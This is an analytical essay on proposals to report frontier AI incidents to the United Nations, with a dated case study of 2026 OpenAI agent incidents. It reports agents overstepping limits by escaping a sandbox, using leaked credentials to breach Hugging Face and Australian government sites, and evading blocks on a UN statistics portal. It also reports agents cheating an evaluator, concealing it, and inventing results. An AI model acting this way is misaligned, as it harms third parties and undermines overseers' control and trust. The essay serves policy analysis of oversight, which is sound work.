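# Arguments against reporting frontier AI incidents to the United Nations

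## What reporting an AI incident to the United Nations would mean

The idea of reporting frontier AI incidents to the United Nations took official form in 2023, when a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General said the world needed a common way to monitor AI risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, which are programs that use such a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies, mostly in the United States or China, build these systems, and people almost everywhere use them. When a system fails or someone misuses it, the governments whose citizens are affected may have no legal power over the company that knows what happened. Supporters of UN-level reporting want to give those governments a way to find out. Critics doubt that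 the UN can do this, and some doubt that any exchange of reports between governments could.

In this debate, "the UN" means the Secretariat in New York and any body open to all UN member states, including related agencies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Calls for shared reporting revived in September 2026, renewing the question of whether the UN is the right place to send reports.

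### Incidents and near misses

In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. It listed four kinds of harm: injury to people or their health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and damage to property, communities or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with others in use and finds one large difference: the OECD requires that harm has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, also includes "near harm".

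A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If an agent breaks out of its test environment and its operators stop it before it damages anything outside, the database could list the case, but the OECD would not count it as an incident.

This matters more for frontier AI than for most technologies, because many of the events that worry specialists have no victims yet. Existing reporting laws treat such events unevenly. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident" only if harm has occurred. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious incidents. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, has four categories of "critical safety incident". Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control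 over a model count if they result in death or injury. A third category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version had tied reporting to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

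So the EU Act would not require a company to report the escaped agent that hurt nobody, and California would require a report only if the agent had deceived its developer while escaping and raised the risk of catastrophe. A UN body that relied on reports from national authorities would have the same gaps, because governments can forward what companies tell them, and the law often doesn't require companies to disclose near misses.

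Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled when one AI incident ends and another begins, or whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If the same flaw in the same model shows up in forty countries, an international register might receive forty reports or one. Sidhu and colleagues also note that mature high-risk industries routinely record near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

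### Four jobs under one name

People who argue about "reporting to the UN" often have different activities in mind. At least four are worth separating.

Notification means quickly telling those at risk that an incident has happened. The message can be very short (which system, what it is doing, what to disconnect), and it loses most of its value within days, sometimes hours. Pooled learning is the slow collection of reports so that others can avoid the same failure. A delay of some months does little harm, but the reports must give an honest account of causes, and near misses are as useful as disasters. Classifying severity means placing an incident on a common scale, so that a ministry without AI specialists can tell a nuisance from an emergency. Experts need enough detail to judge severity, but only a few people need to see that detail. Coordinating an emergency response is the most demanding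 of the four. Somebody has to ask governments and companies to act, perhaps by suspending a service or isolating a network, and they have to be willing to listen.

An objection to reporting for one of these purposes may not apply to another. An office that takes six weeks to circulate a document is too slow for notification but adequate for pooled learning. If the technical details of an attack are too dangerous to share with every member state, withholding them would badly impair pooled learning but might not weaken a two-line warning. A government that refuses to take orders from an international body would cripple emergency response, but it might still send in a yearly summary of what went wrong. The strength of the sceptics' case therefore depends on the purpose of reporting, and the proposals themselves have shifted from one purpose to another.

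### What the advisory body proposed in 2023

The UN Secretary-General announced his AI Advisory Body in October 2023. Kaye (2024) reports in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* that its thirty-nine members came from industry, government, universities and civil society, and that they produced a thirty-page text within two months. That text, the *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, listed seven functions that international governance of AI should perform. The sixth was "Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response".

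The members argued that the world needed a capacity to "monitor, report, and rapidly respond" because AI is a borderless technology. They said that AI models might make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, that AI-enabled tools raised the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, and that nobody could rule out a system escaping control. They wrote only one sentence about how reporting would work, citing as models the IAEA's practices for mutual reassurance on nuclear safety and security and the World Health Organization's disease surveillance.

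A table at the end estimated how long each piece would take to set up. Horizon scanning, meaning a periodic look ahead at coming risks, could start within six to twelve months. An emergency response capacity with "off-switches" would take thirty-six months, as would information-sharing mechanisms, which the members filed under enforcement and which had to "respect commercial and national security information". Even the people proposing the function placed these parts among the slowest to build, and they saw from the start that secrecy would be a problem. The members also planned a scale for rating the risk of AI models, but they did not propose one for rating incidents.

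### Early doubts

On 28 February 2024 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, hosted a workshop on the interim report with the Advisory Body and the research programme Responsible AI UK. About fifty people attended, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The Society's staff wrote the summary, *The United Nations’ role in international AI governance* (2024), which does not commit attendees to the views in it. It is therefore better evidence of which doubts were raised than of who held them.

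It states bluntly that "the purpose or outcome of reporting to the UN" remained unclear. The interim report did not explain what would happen after an incident was reported. The participants also had trouble defining an AI incident. A crash involving a self-driving car is also a matter for transport investigators, and AI often amplifies a harm that exists without it, such as a cyberattack or a false rumour. They asked whether near misses would count. They thought it might do more good to strengthen the regulators that already handle health or biological weapons than to build a separate system for AI.

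Defining an incident has become somewhat easier since then. The OECD published a common framework for incident reports in 2025, and the European and American laws described above have given companies working definitions, though these do not match. Restricting the system to frontier AI also excludes most of the car crashes. It still covers cyberattacks in which a frontier model did part of the work, and it remains hard to say whose incident such an attack is. The doubt about purpose has weakened less, and it applies to any scheme that specifies who receives reports but not what the recipient does with them.

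The workshop still saw a role for the UN. According to the Royal Society summary, the UN could usefully categorise incidents with experts from several fields and serve as a hub that passes knowledge to the units that respond, "rather than spearheading response efforts". Of the four jobs, the UN would therefore handle severity classification and pooled learning but would not lead in emergencies.

A second critique came from two civil society organisations, Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Non-profit Law (ECNL). *AI Global Governance* (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024), written for them, examined seventeen governance mechanisms as possible models for AI, from the climate panel to the World Trade Organization, and judged each by its effect on human rights. It objected to the choice of the IAEA as an inspiration for incident reporting, arguing that the agency both promotes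 and polices nuclear energy and was too slow to respond to the Fukushima disaster. It recommended establishing risk monitoring early, with the capacity to collect information in real time, and leaving rapid response until last, because governments had not yet agreed on what a response might involve.

The study makes only a brief remark about Fukushima, and it was a draft based on public sources and a limited number of interviews. The remark also concerns emergency response, and an agency that is slow in a crisis can still keep a decent archive of lessons from past ones. The same study praises the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), itself a UN agency, for its timely and effective reaction to COVID-19, so its evidence does not support the broader claim that UN agencies are inherently slow.

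### What survived into the final report

The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024) recommended a twice-yearly policy dialogue at which participants could "share voluntarily significant AI incidents that stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies". Little else of the sixth function, reporting, remained in the report's seven recommendations.

Reporting an AI incident to the United Nations would be voluntary and would take place at scheduled meetings, so it could not serve as prompt notification. Incidents that a company contained on its own or that a competent national agency dealt with would not qualify, and neither would most near misses. Participants could share some lessons, but only from incidents serious enough to have overwhelmed those responsible for handling them.

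The members' consultations had shown that the case for an agency with "reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers" had not been made so far, and that member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. Another reason was that the members were aiming for what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. Sceptics can fairly cite this passage, since it comes from the UN's own advisers. But the finding concerns cost and political will in 2024, and it covers reporting together with verification and enforcement, which are far more intrusive. It does not show that governments would have refused a channel for reporting alone.

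The UN AI Advisory Body also described an international AI agency that states might one day create. Its possible tasks included receiving and investigating reports of incidents or misuse and coordinating emergency responses. The possible triggers for creating it included the prospect of uncontrollable systems, the deployment of systems that no one could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". The body conceded that this plan had a weakness, because AI systems are so fast and opaque that governments that wait until the danger is plain could miss the chance to act. In the meantime, it proposed monitoring through a scientific panel and, over time, letting the policy dialogue become a place for sharing information about incidents, again modelled on the IAEA and the WHO.

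### The Compact, the resolution and the present mandates

On 22 September 2024, the United Nations General Assembly adopted the *Global Digital Compact* as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the compact, member states decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They left the terms of both for later talks, led by Costa Rica and Spain. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who had been the Advisory Body's research lead, called the negotiation "arduous" in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*.

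Early warning was the closest the Panel came during those talks to a job in which speed mattered. In February 2025, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) had the Panel conducting horizon scanning and offering "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". By June the phrase had gone from the revised draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), and it did not return. The change may mean little, because the February paper collected ideas from consultations and did not claim to propose wording, and the drafts do not show who wanted the phrase out or why. An early warning about where a technology is heading also differs from an incident alert that a particular system has just failed.

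The UN General Assembly set the terms for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The Panel's forty members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They synthesise and analyse "existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and may add thematic briefs and up to two updates a year. The Global Dialogue meets annually for no more than two days, so that governments and other participants can discuss cooperation and share "best practices and lessons learned". Both bodies must keep to non-military matters. The Secretary-General must support them from existing resources and voluntary contributions, and the Assembly may reconsider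 their terms when it reviews the Compact at its eighty-second session.

Neither body, then, has a mandate to receive incident reports. The resolution does not require governments or companies to report incidents, set up an office to receive reports, or provide a way to alert other states or respond to emergencies. It also omits the voluntary incident-sharing clause from the 2024 recommendations. Some shared learning would still be possible. A government could describe an incident at the Dialogue as a lesson learned, and the Panel could devote a brief to incidents that are already public.

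The UN AI Advisory Body observed in 2024 that many UN entities deal with some aspect of AI, but none has a comprehensive mandate for it. A specialised agency might learn of an AI failure through its ordinary work, for example because a disease spread or an aircraft crashed. The UN General Assembly encouraged such agencies to take the work of the Panel and the Dialogue into account "within their respective mandates and resources", but this gives them no new reporting task.

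Both institutions are now at work. The Panel has issued the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and the United Nations transcript *Setting the Scene* shows that Secretary-General António Guterres attended the opening of the Dialogue. Incident reporting still comes up at UN meetings. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica proposed that states make progress on "interoperable incident reporting" before the 2027 Dialogue, along with shared terminology and comparable risk classifications. Interoperable reporting would mean that national systems record incidents in compatible ways, so that one country's report makes sense in another. This would prepare states to learn from each other's incidents, and they could do it without reporting any to the UN.

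If states did want a UN reporting system, national authorities would most likely collect the facts and pass them to the UN. Fournier-Tombs, writing about risk assessments in general, noted in The Global Observatory that the WHO, ICAO and the IAEA all use this arrangement. It costs the UN little and draws on local knowledge, but the reports vary in quality, and some arrive late or incomplete.

### The four sceptical arguments

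No one has set out in one place the whole case against reporting AI incidents to the UN. It consists of four arguments, some with clearer proponents than others.

1. The UN is too slow. AI incidents unfold in hours or days, while a body of nearly two hundred states moves by consensus and scheduled meetings; the Royal Society summary describes this tension between legitimacy and pace, and Canales and colleagues make the charge against the IAEA in particular.

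2. Private companies hold the information. The Royal Society summary comes closest to this argument, observing that AI developers, unlike airlines, need not share any information in order to do business. The difficulty would face a group of five governments as well as the UN.

3. The details are too dangerous to circulate, because a full account of how a system failed can help someone repeat the failure, and every additional recipient is another possible leak. In the early debate over the UN proposals this argument has no outright champion; the nearest thing to it is the condition the UN AI Advisory Body set in 2023, that sharing must respect commercial and national security information.

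4. Politics would spoil the system or starve it. States would use reports to accuse their rivals and would hold back their own, and the United States, home to many of the leading companies, has rejected UN governance of AI since 2025; a milder version is the UN AI Advisory Body's own finding that member states had little appetite for an agency with reporting powers.

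## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026: who was told, and when

All four arguments concern what happens to information after an AI system fails. In 2026, a series of failures at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made it possible to trace that information date by date. Between April and July, agents that OpenAI was training or testing reached outside systems that nobody had meant them to reach. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and accessed four Australian government websites without permission. They very probably also scanned a United Nations statistics site more than 16,000 times.

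In each case, OpenAI had the best evidence of what its agents had done, but someone else owned the systems involved. Supporters of UN-level reporting have this situation in mind.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to a "sandbox", a test environment cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through an internal service that supplied them with software. They found Hugging Face users' login details exposed online. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get into part of its infrastructure, where they looked for material that would help them pass the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600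 actions, most of which failed.

The dates below are OpenAI's, but two entries rely on other sources. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, a law firm's summary of press coverage, is the source for the report to the FBI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which relays what an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg, is the source for the undated contact with the authorities.

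| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to a hacking evaluation and let the run continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the internal software service, and reports the flaw to its maker, JFrog | OpenAI; JFrog, about the flaw |
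| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by a new route | Nobody yet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 16 July at the latest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach by an unidentified AI agent | The public |
| By 20 July | Hugging Face reports the intrusion to the FBI | The FBI |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to link its agents to the breach, and it tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
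| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible | The public |
| Undated | OpenAI communicates with law enforcement and other government authorities | Authorities that KQED does not name |

Published accounts disagree about who discovered the agents. In its first statement, OpenAI said that its own security team noticed the odd behaviour, Hugging Face's team stopped it, and the two then got in touch. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* gives that version. A law firm's briefing, HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), says OpenAI learned of the problem only after Hugging Face announced it. According to the later technical report, both accounts are partly right. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.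 OpenAI's monitoring raised an internal alarm on 19 July. Staff connected the alarm to the breach a day later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

Sources also differ on how long the delay was. Lowenstein Sandler counted roughly ten days from the agents' escape until OpenAI attributed the activity to its own testing. According to dates OpenAI gave later, the agents reached the internet on 8 July, which makes the delay twelve days.

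The dates before July are more damaging to OpenAI. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation run. According to OpenAI's own chronology, a team saw the forbidden internet access around 26 May, but the decision to let a run continue came a month later. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company also found evidence that its training had inadvertently rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in this way. Other developers could use that finding, but it did not become public until late August, three months after the first signs.

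No reporting duty could have produced a warning between 11 and 19 July, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents had attacked anyone. A near-miss report in late May or June could have come weeks before the breach, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to write it. By the company's account, the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of what the agents were doing, and a UN body would not have fixed that.

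OpenAI did warn JFrog quickly about the flaw in JFrog's software, a day after confirming that agents had taken over the service. The software industry has an established routine for this, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately so that the maker can fix it. OpenAI had no comparable routine for telling outsiders that its agents had been getting out.

### What governments heard

The victim notified the FBI. OpenAI's description of its initial response lists Hugging Face and JFrog among the parties it worked with but no government authority, although its spokesperson told Bloomberg that there had been contact with authorities. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company by late August, so at least one state government wanted more information than OpenAI had volunteered.

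OpenAI has its headquarters in California, which has a law on reporting AI incidents, SB 53. KQED reported that the law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because the breach did not kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This is KQED's own reading of the law. It quotes no state agency on the point, and the law's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, told KQED only that he still thought the law was strong.

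Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, were less certain. They agreed that the three categories requiring harm did not apply and then examined the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer. They doubted that the exclusion for evaluations would protect OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to provoke the deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. They could not decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the last condition, a material increase in catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to meet after a breach that caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

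The deception condition looks easier to satisfy now, because the Scientific Panel concluded in September that agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it. Whether the risk condition was met is as doubtful as before. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the law makes reporting depend on facts that only a report would reveal. If OpenAI had filed a report, it would have gone to the governor's emergency office, with no requirement to tell the public.

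It is harder to establish what OpenAI told the European Union. On 5 September OpenAI said that it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies worldwide, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026), but the article's summary names none of them. A notice to the EU could have triggered some procedures. OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. Data protection law would also have applied if the agents had exposed personal data, because, as HSF Kramer explains, it makes no difference that the attacker was not human.

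Constantin reported that Europe's rules might not cover the internal research model that OpenAI blamed, and in July Arnold and Llerena described enforcement of the AI Act as still to come. A notice to the EU would not have automatically reached other countries either. The Act allows the EU to share such information with outside governments with which it has confidentiality agreements, so a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta could not count on seeing it.

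An intergovernmental record of the breach appeared within days. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), a 25 July entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, classes the breach as an incident because harm had already happened. But the monitor's text is partly generated by AI, and the monitor carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Because it works from press coverage, governments could not learn anything from it that the press had not already reported.

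### The Australian agencies

The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to review old training runs, and it found that its models had got into Australian government websites in June. The agencies were Services Australia (its Medicare statistics service), the Victorian Department of Health, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the dates.

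| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Models access the four sites during training |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity in its records |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells Services Australia and the Victorian health department |
| 18 September | OpenAI tells the crime statistics bureau |
| Week of 21 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals the Medicare breach at a press conference in New York |
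| 24 September | OpenAI tells the Institute of Health and Welfare |
| By 29 September | OpenAI apologises and names all four agencies |

The Medicare case was the most serious. A test model that had been asked for a spending figure could not find it, broke into the system, and took internal files and login credentials. OpenAI said no agency had lost records about individual patients or crimes. The material the models downloaded from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public.

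OpenAI waited nearly four weeks after the discovery to give the first notice, and the last agency did not hear until almost six weeks after the discovery. The company did not have to go through any international body to contact the people it needed to call, so the slowness that sceptics blame on the UN did not cause this delay. OpenAI has admitted that it should have given an earlier warning, and it has promised a taskforce of outside experts to propose better rules for reporting such cases.

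The episode is a strong argument for some deadline on notifying victims, but a weaker one for sending the notice through the UN, since Australia could set such a deadline itself or agree on one with the United States. Governments also withhold information. Services Australia had known for at least eleven days when the prime minister told the public.

### The scans of UNCTADstat

Rowan Howard-Jones, an independent engineer, found that AI agents had scanned UNCTADstat, the statistics site of UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), more than 16,000 times. When the site refused them, the agents used proxies and disguised requests to get the data, which was public. *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes the findings, and *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (Arete News, 2026) gives UNCTAD's account.

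| Date (2026) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April – 19 June | Agents scan the site | Howard-Jones, in Riley; UNCTAD gives "between April and June" |
| Before 26 September | Howard-Jones tells UNCTAD's security team how the agents got past one of the site's blocks | Riley |
| 26 September | Howard-Jones publishes the findings | Riley |
| By 27 September | OpenAI says that it is reviewing them and has offered the UN a briefing | Riley |
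| By 28 September | UNCTAD says that OpenAI has notified it of the activity | Arete News |

The accounts differ in how firmly they tie the scans to OpenAI. Howard-Jones thought it "highly likely" that OpenAI ran the agents, but the evidence was circumstantial. Some of the pages the agents built carried labels that pointed to ChatGPT or OpenAI, and some of the network addresses involved had also been used to edit a German wiki where OpenAI's agents had coordinated with one another. Howard-Jones did not call the activity hacking. OpenAI's spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the link. UNCTAD made the link most firmly, citing OpenAI's own notice, and a UN under-secretary-general, Melissa Fleming, called the organisation "the victim of a rogue AI model". UNCTAD also said that no confidential information had leaked and that the service had kept running.

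It is unclear whether OpenAI notified UNCTAD before or after it learned of Howard-Jones's findings. If it did so before, the company's own review was working. The spokeswoman mentioned the findings and the offer of a briefing together, which suggests but does not prove that OpenAI contacted UNCTAD after it learned of them. Either way, more than three months had passed since the last scan.

UNCTAD responded by calling for mandatory reporting. Its experience as a victim whose website was affected gives that call some weight, but doesn't show how well the UN would handle reports about other people's websites.

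### Notices on a rolling basis

*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) summarises a company statement that it had contacted dozens of affected parties. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) gives a later count of more than 100 organisations by 26 September. OpenAI said it was sending notices as its review went on, starting with cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls, impaired a service or otherwise damaged a site. It also published summaries of what the agents had done, with the names removed. A government reading them could learn what kinds of intrusion to look for, but not whether its own agencies were among the targets.

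An international register would have had trouble counting these notices, and its classification of the breach would also have changed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the breach mainly as a security problem and only later as misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways their developers had not intended. The register would have classified a report filed in July as a cybersecurity incident, and anyone searching for misalignment would have missed it until somebody revised the entry.

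Public knowledge of the German wiki incident depended heavily on OpenAI's willingness to speak. The company confirmed in early September that its agents had been using the site. By then, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing. The incident was neither an obvious security breach nor serious harm, so it did not fit cleanly into either of the EU code's categories. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting misalignment. Outside accounts differed even on which site was involved. MLex called the incident a hack of Wikipedia in Germany, while Riley identifies the site as DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki.

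The public first learned of the three main cases from Hugging Face, the Australian prime minister and Howard-Jones, not from OpenAI. Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI identified its own models as the attacker, voluntarily or nearly so. Existing channels worked best where the victim had noticed the intrusion itself and had someone to contact. Hugging Face has a security team, which caught the agents during the intrusion. The Australian agencies learned of June's intrusions only in September, when OpenAI told them.

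### The Scientific Panel's brief

On 21 September 2026, exactly two months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on both companies' disclosures, wider research, and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The brief cites no confidential sources, and the Panel's mandate gives it no power to demand them.

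The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave its main conclusion in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that let it do so. The Panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said all three came together in a real system in this incident. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, the UN's news service reported in *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026). The immediate lesson, in the Panel's view, was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the Panel was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe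 loss of control or estimate the probability of one.

The Panel observed that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. That is the best argument for pooling lessons from incidents, and it now comes from a UN body. The Panel also reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle failures, and presented their approaches as options without recommending any.

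Two months is quick for pooled learning, but the Panel had limited material. It could know only what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published and what METR had been able to see. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR had agreed to a brief review of specific questions and had said explicitly that this was not a comprehensive search for root causes. The scans of UNCTADstat, one of the UN's own sites, became public five days after the Panel's press release, which does not mention them.

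Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the Panel's choice of incident, to what they see as its opacity and above all to its framing of the case. They argue that the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do. The company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They contend that calling this a loss of control shifts the blame from the company to the model, even though corporate liability law already gives grounds for action.

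The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. The Panel put neglected cybersecurity first among the lessons, and the brief discusses liability, including the difficulty of proving what caused a loss. But Tucker and colleagues have identified a risk that any reporting system would face. A company that describes its own failure decides which causes to emphasize, and a reader who has only that description will find it hard to emphasize others.

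It is uncertain how far this applies beyond OpenAI. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and Chinese developers did not mean they had had none. The damage was also modest and nobody died, so the incidents provide no evidence of how these channels would perform in an emergency. A breach of a ministry in Beijing might also have gone very differently, because the foreign government most directly affected here was a close ally of the United States, whose prime minister could complain about an American company without anyone suspecting an intelligence operation.

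The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has catalogued 44 cases in which leading companies' agents escaped from a test, invented their results or did something their users had not wanted. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse the training data. The Scientific Panel did not have this access when it wrote its brief.

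## The argument that private companies hold the information

Sceptics start from the fact that only the companies that built the models can give investigators the access METR wants. A few firms hold the logs, transcripts and model versions needed to understand an incident. A UN body deals with states and cannot compel a company to hand anything over, and most states don't have the information either. If all of this is true, a UN reporting system would receive little more than companies had already chosen to publish.

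Nobody has defended the argument at length in this form. Most of the evidence for it comes from researchers who want more reporting. They agree with the sceptics that private companies hold the information, but they think the law can change that.

### Who has the evidence

To find out why an agent misbehaved, an investigator needs the transcript, which records the agent's instructions, what it wrote and which tools it used. Server and network logs show what it did to outside systems. The investigator can also rerun the task on a saved copy of the same model version to see whether the behaviour recurs. Developers normally hold all of this, and only they have copies of their unreleased models.

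AI companies hold more records than most outsiders could review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The search eventually covered about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Anthropic had Claude review those. Even with access to all the transcripts, a UN secretariat would have needed similar tools to review them.

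Evidence of the damage is more scattered. The owner of a hacked website has its own logs of the attack, as Hugging Face did. Governments occasionally have more than such logs. For example, Anthropic mentions an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, argue that knowledge of AI incidents may be spread along the whole supply chain. They compare it with wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft, where the American regulator gets most of its reports from one central system and more from at least ten others.

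The sceptics are mostly right that companies hold the evidence of what caused an incident, but often wrong to say the same about its effects. A victim's logs and the name of the model might be enough for a useful warning. But learning from many incidents together depends on knowing their causes, and companies control almost all of that evidence.

Companies can share this material when they want to. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others exchange information about exploitable flaws, attacks on their models and dangerous capabilities, though it says details of how they use the agreement are unclear. If competitors can share such information, commercial secrecy does not rule out all disclosure, but telling a few competitors in confidence is a much smaller step than telling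 193 governments.

### From a treaty to a company

No UN agency can fine OpenAI, and almost no other body made up of states can either. The European Union is the main exception, because its members have given it the power to make laws that bind companies directly, including foreign companies that sell there.

Elsewhere, governments have to build an international reporting duty in stages. They first agree on a treaty, or on new standards under an existing one, in which each promises to report certain incidents to an international body. Because that promise binds only the state, each state then passes a law that sets out what companies must report, to which national authority, and what happens if they don't. The authority checks each company's report against the treaty's threshold, removes anything it isn't allowed to share, and forwards the rest to the international body.

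The process can fail at any stage. A government may refuse to sign a treaty, or sign it and never pass a law to implement it. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and courts often do not apply it to private parties until Congress passes such a law. The national authority may receive a report and not pass it on.

A looser version needs no treaty. An authority that already collects reports under domestic law could voluntarily send them to a UN body. This is the more realistic version for the next few years because several places now have reporting laws and there is no AI incident treaty. It would depend entirely on what those laws require to be reported and whether they allow the reports to be shared with a UN body.

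### What the existing laws collect

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade news site, gives the New York act's deadline and revenue threshold in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and Sidhu and colleagues set out the act's definition of an incident. The EU's duties for general-purpose models come from the AI Act and the Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show how they comply.

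| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state agency | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
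| Trigger | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same definition | A "serious incident" that has caused harm; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach under the Code |
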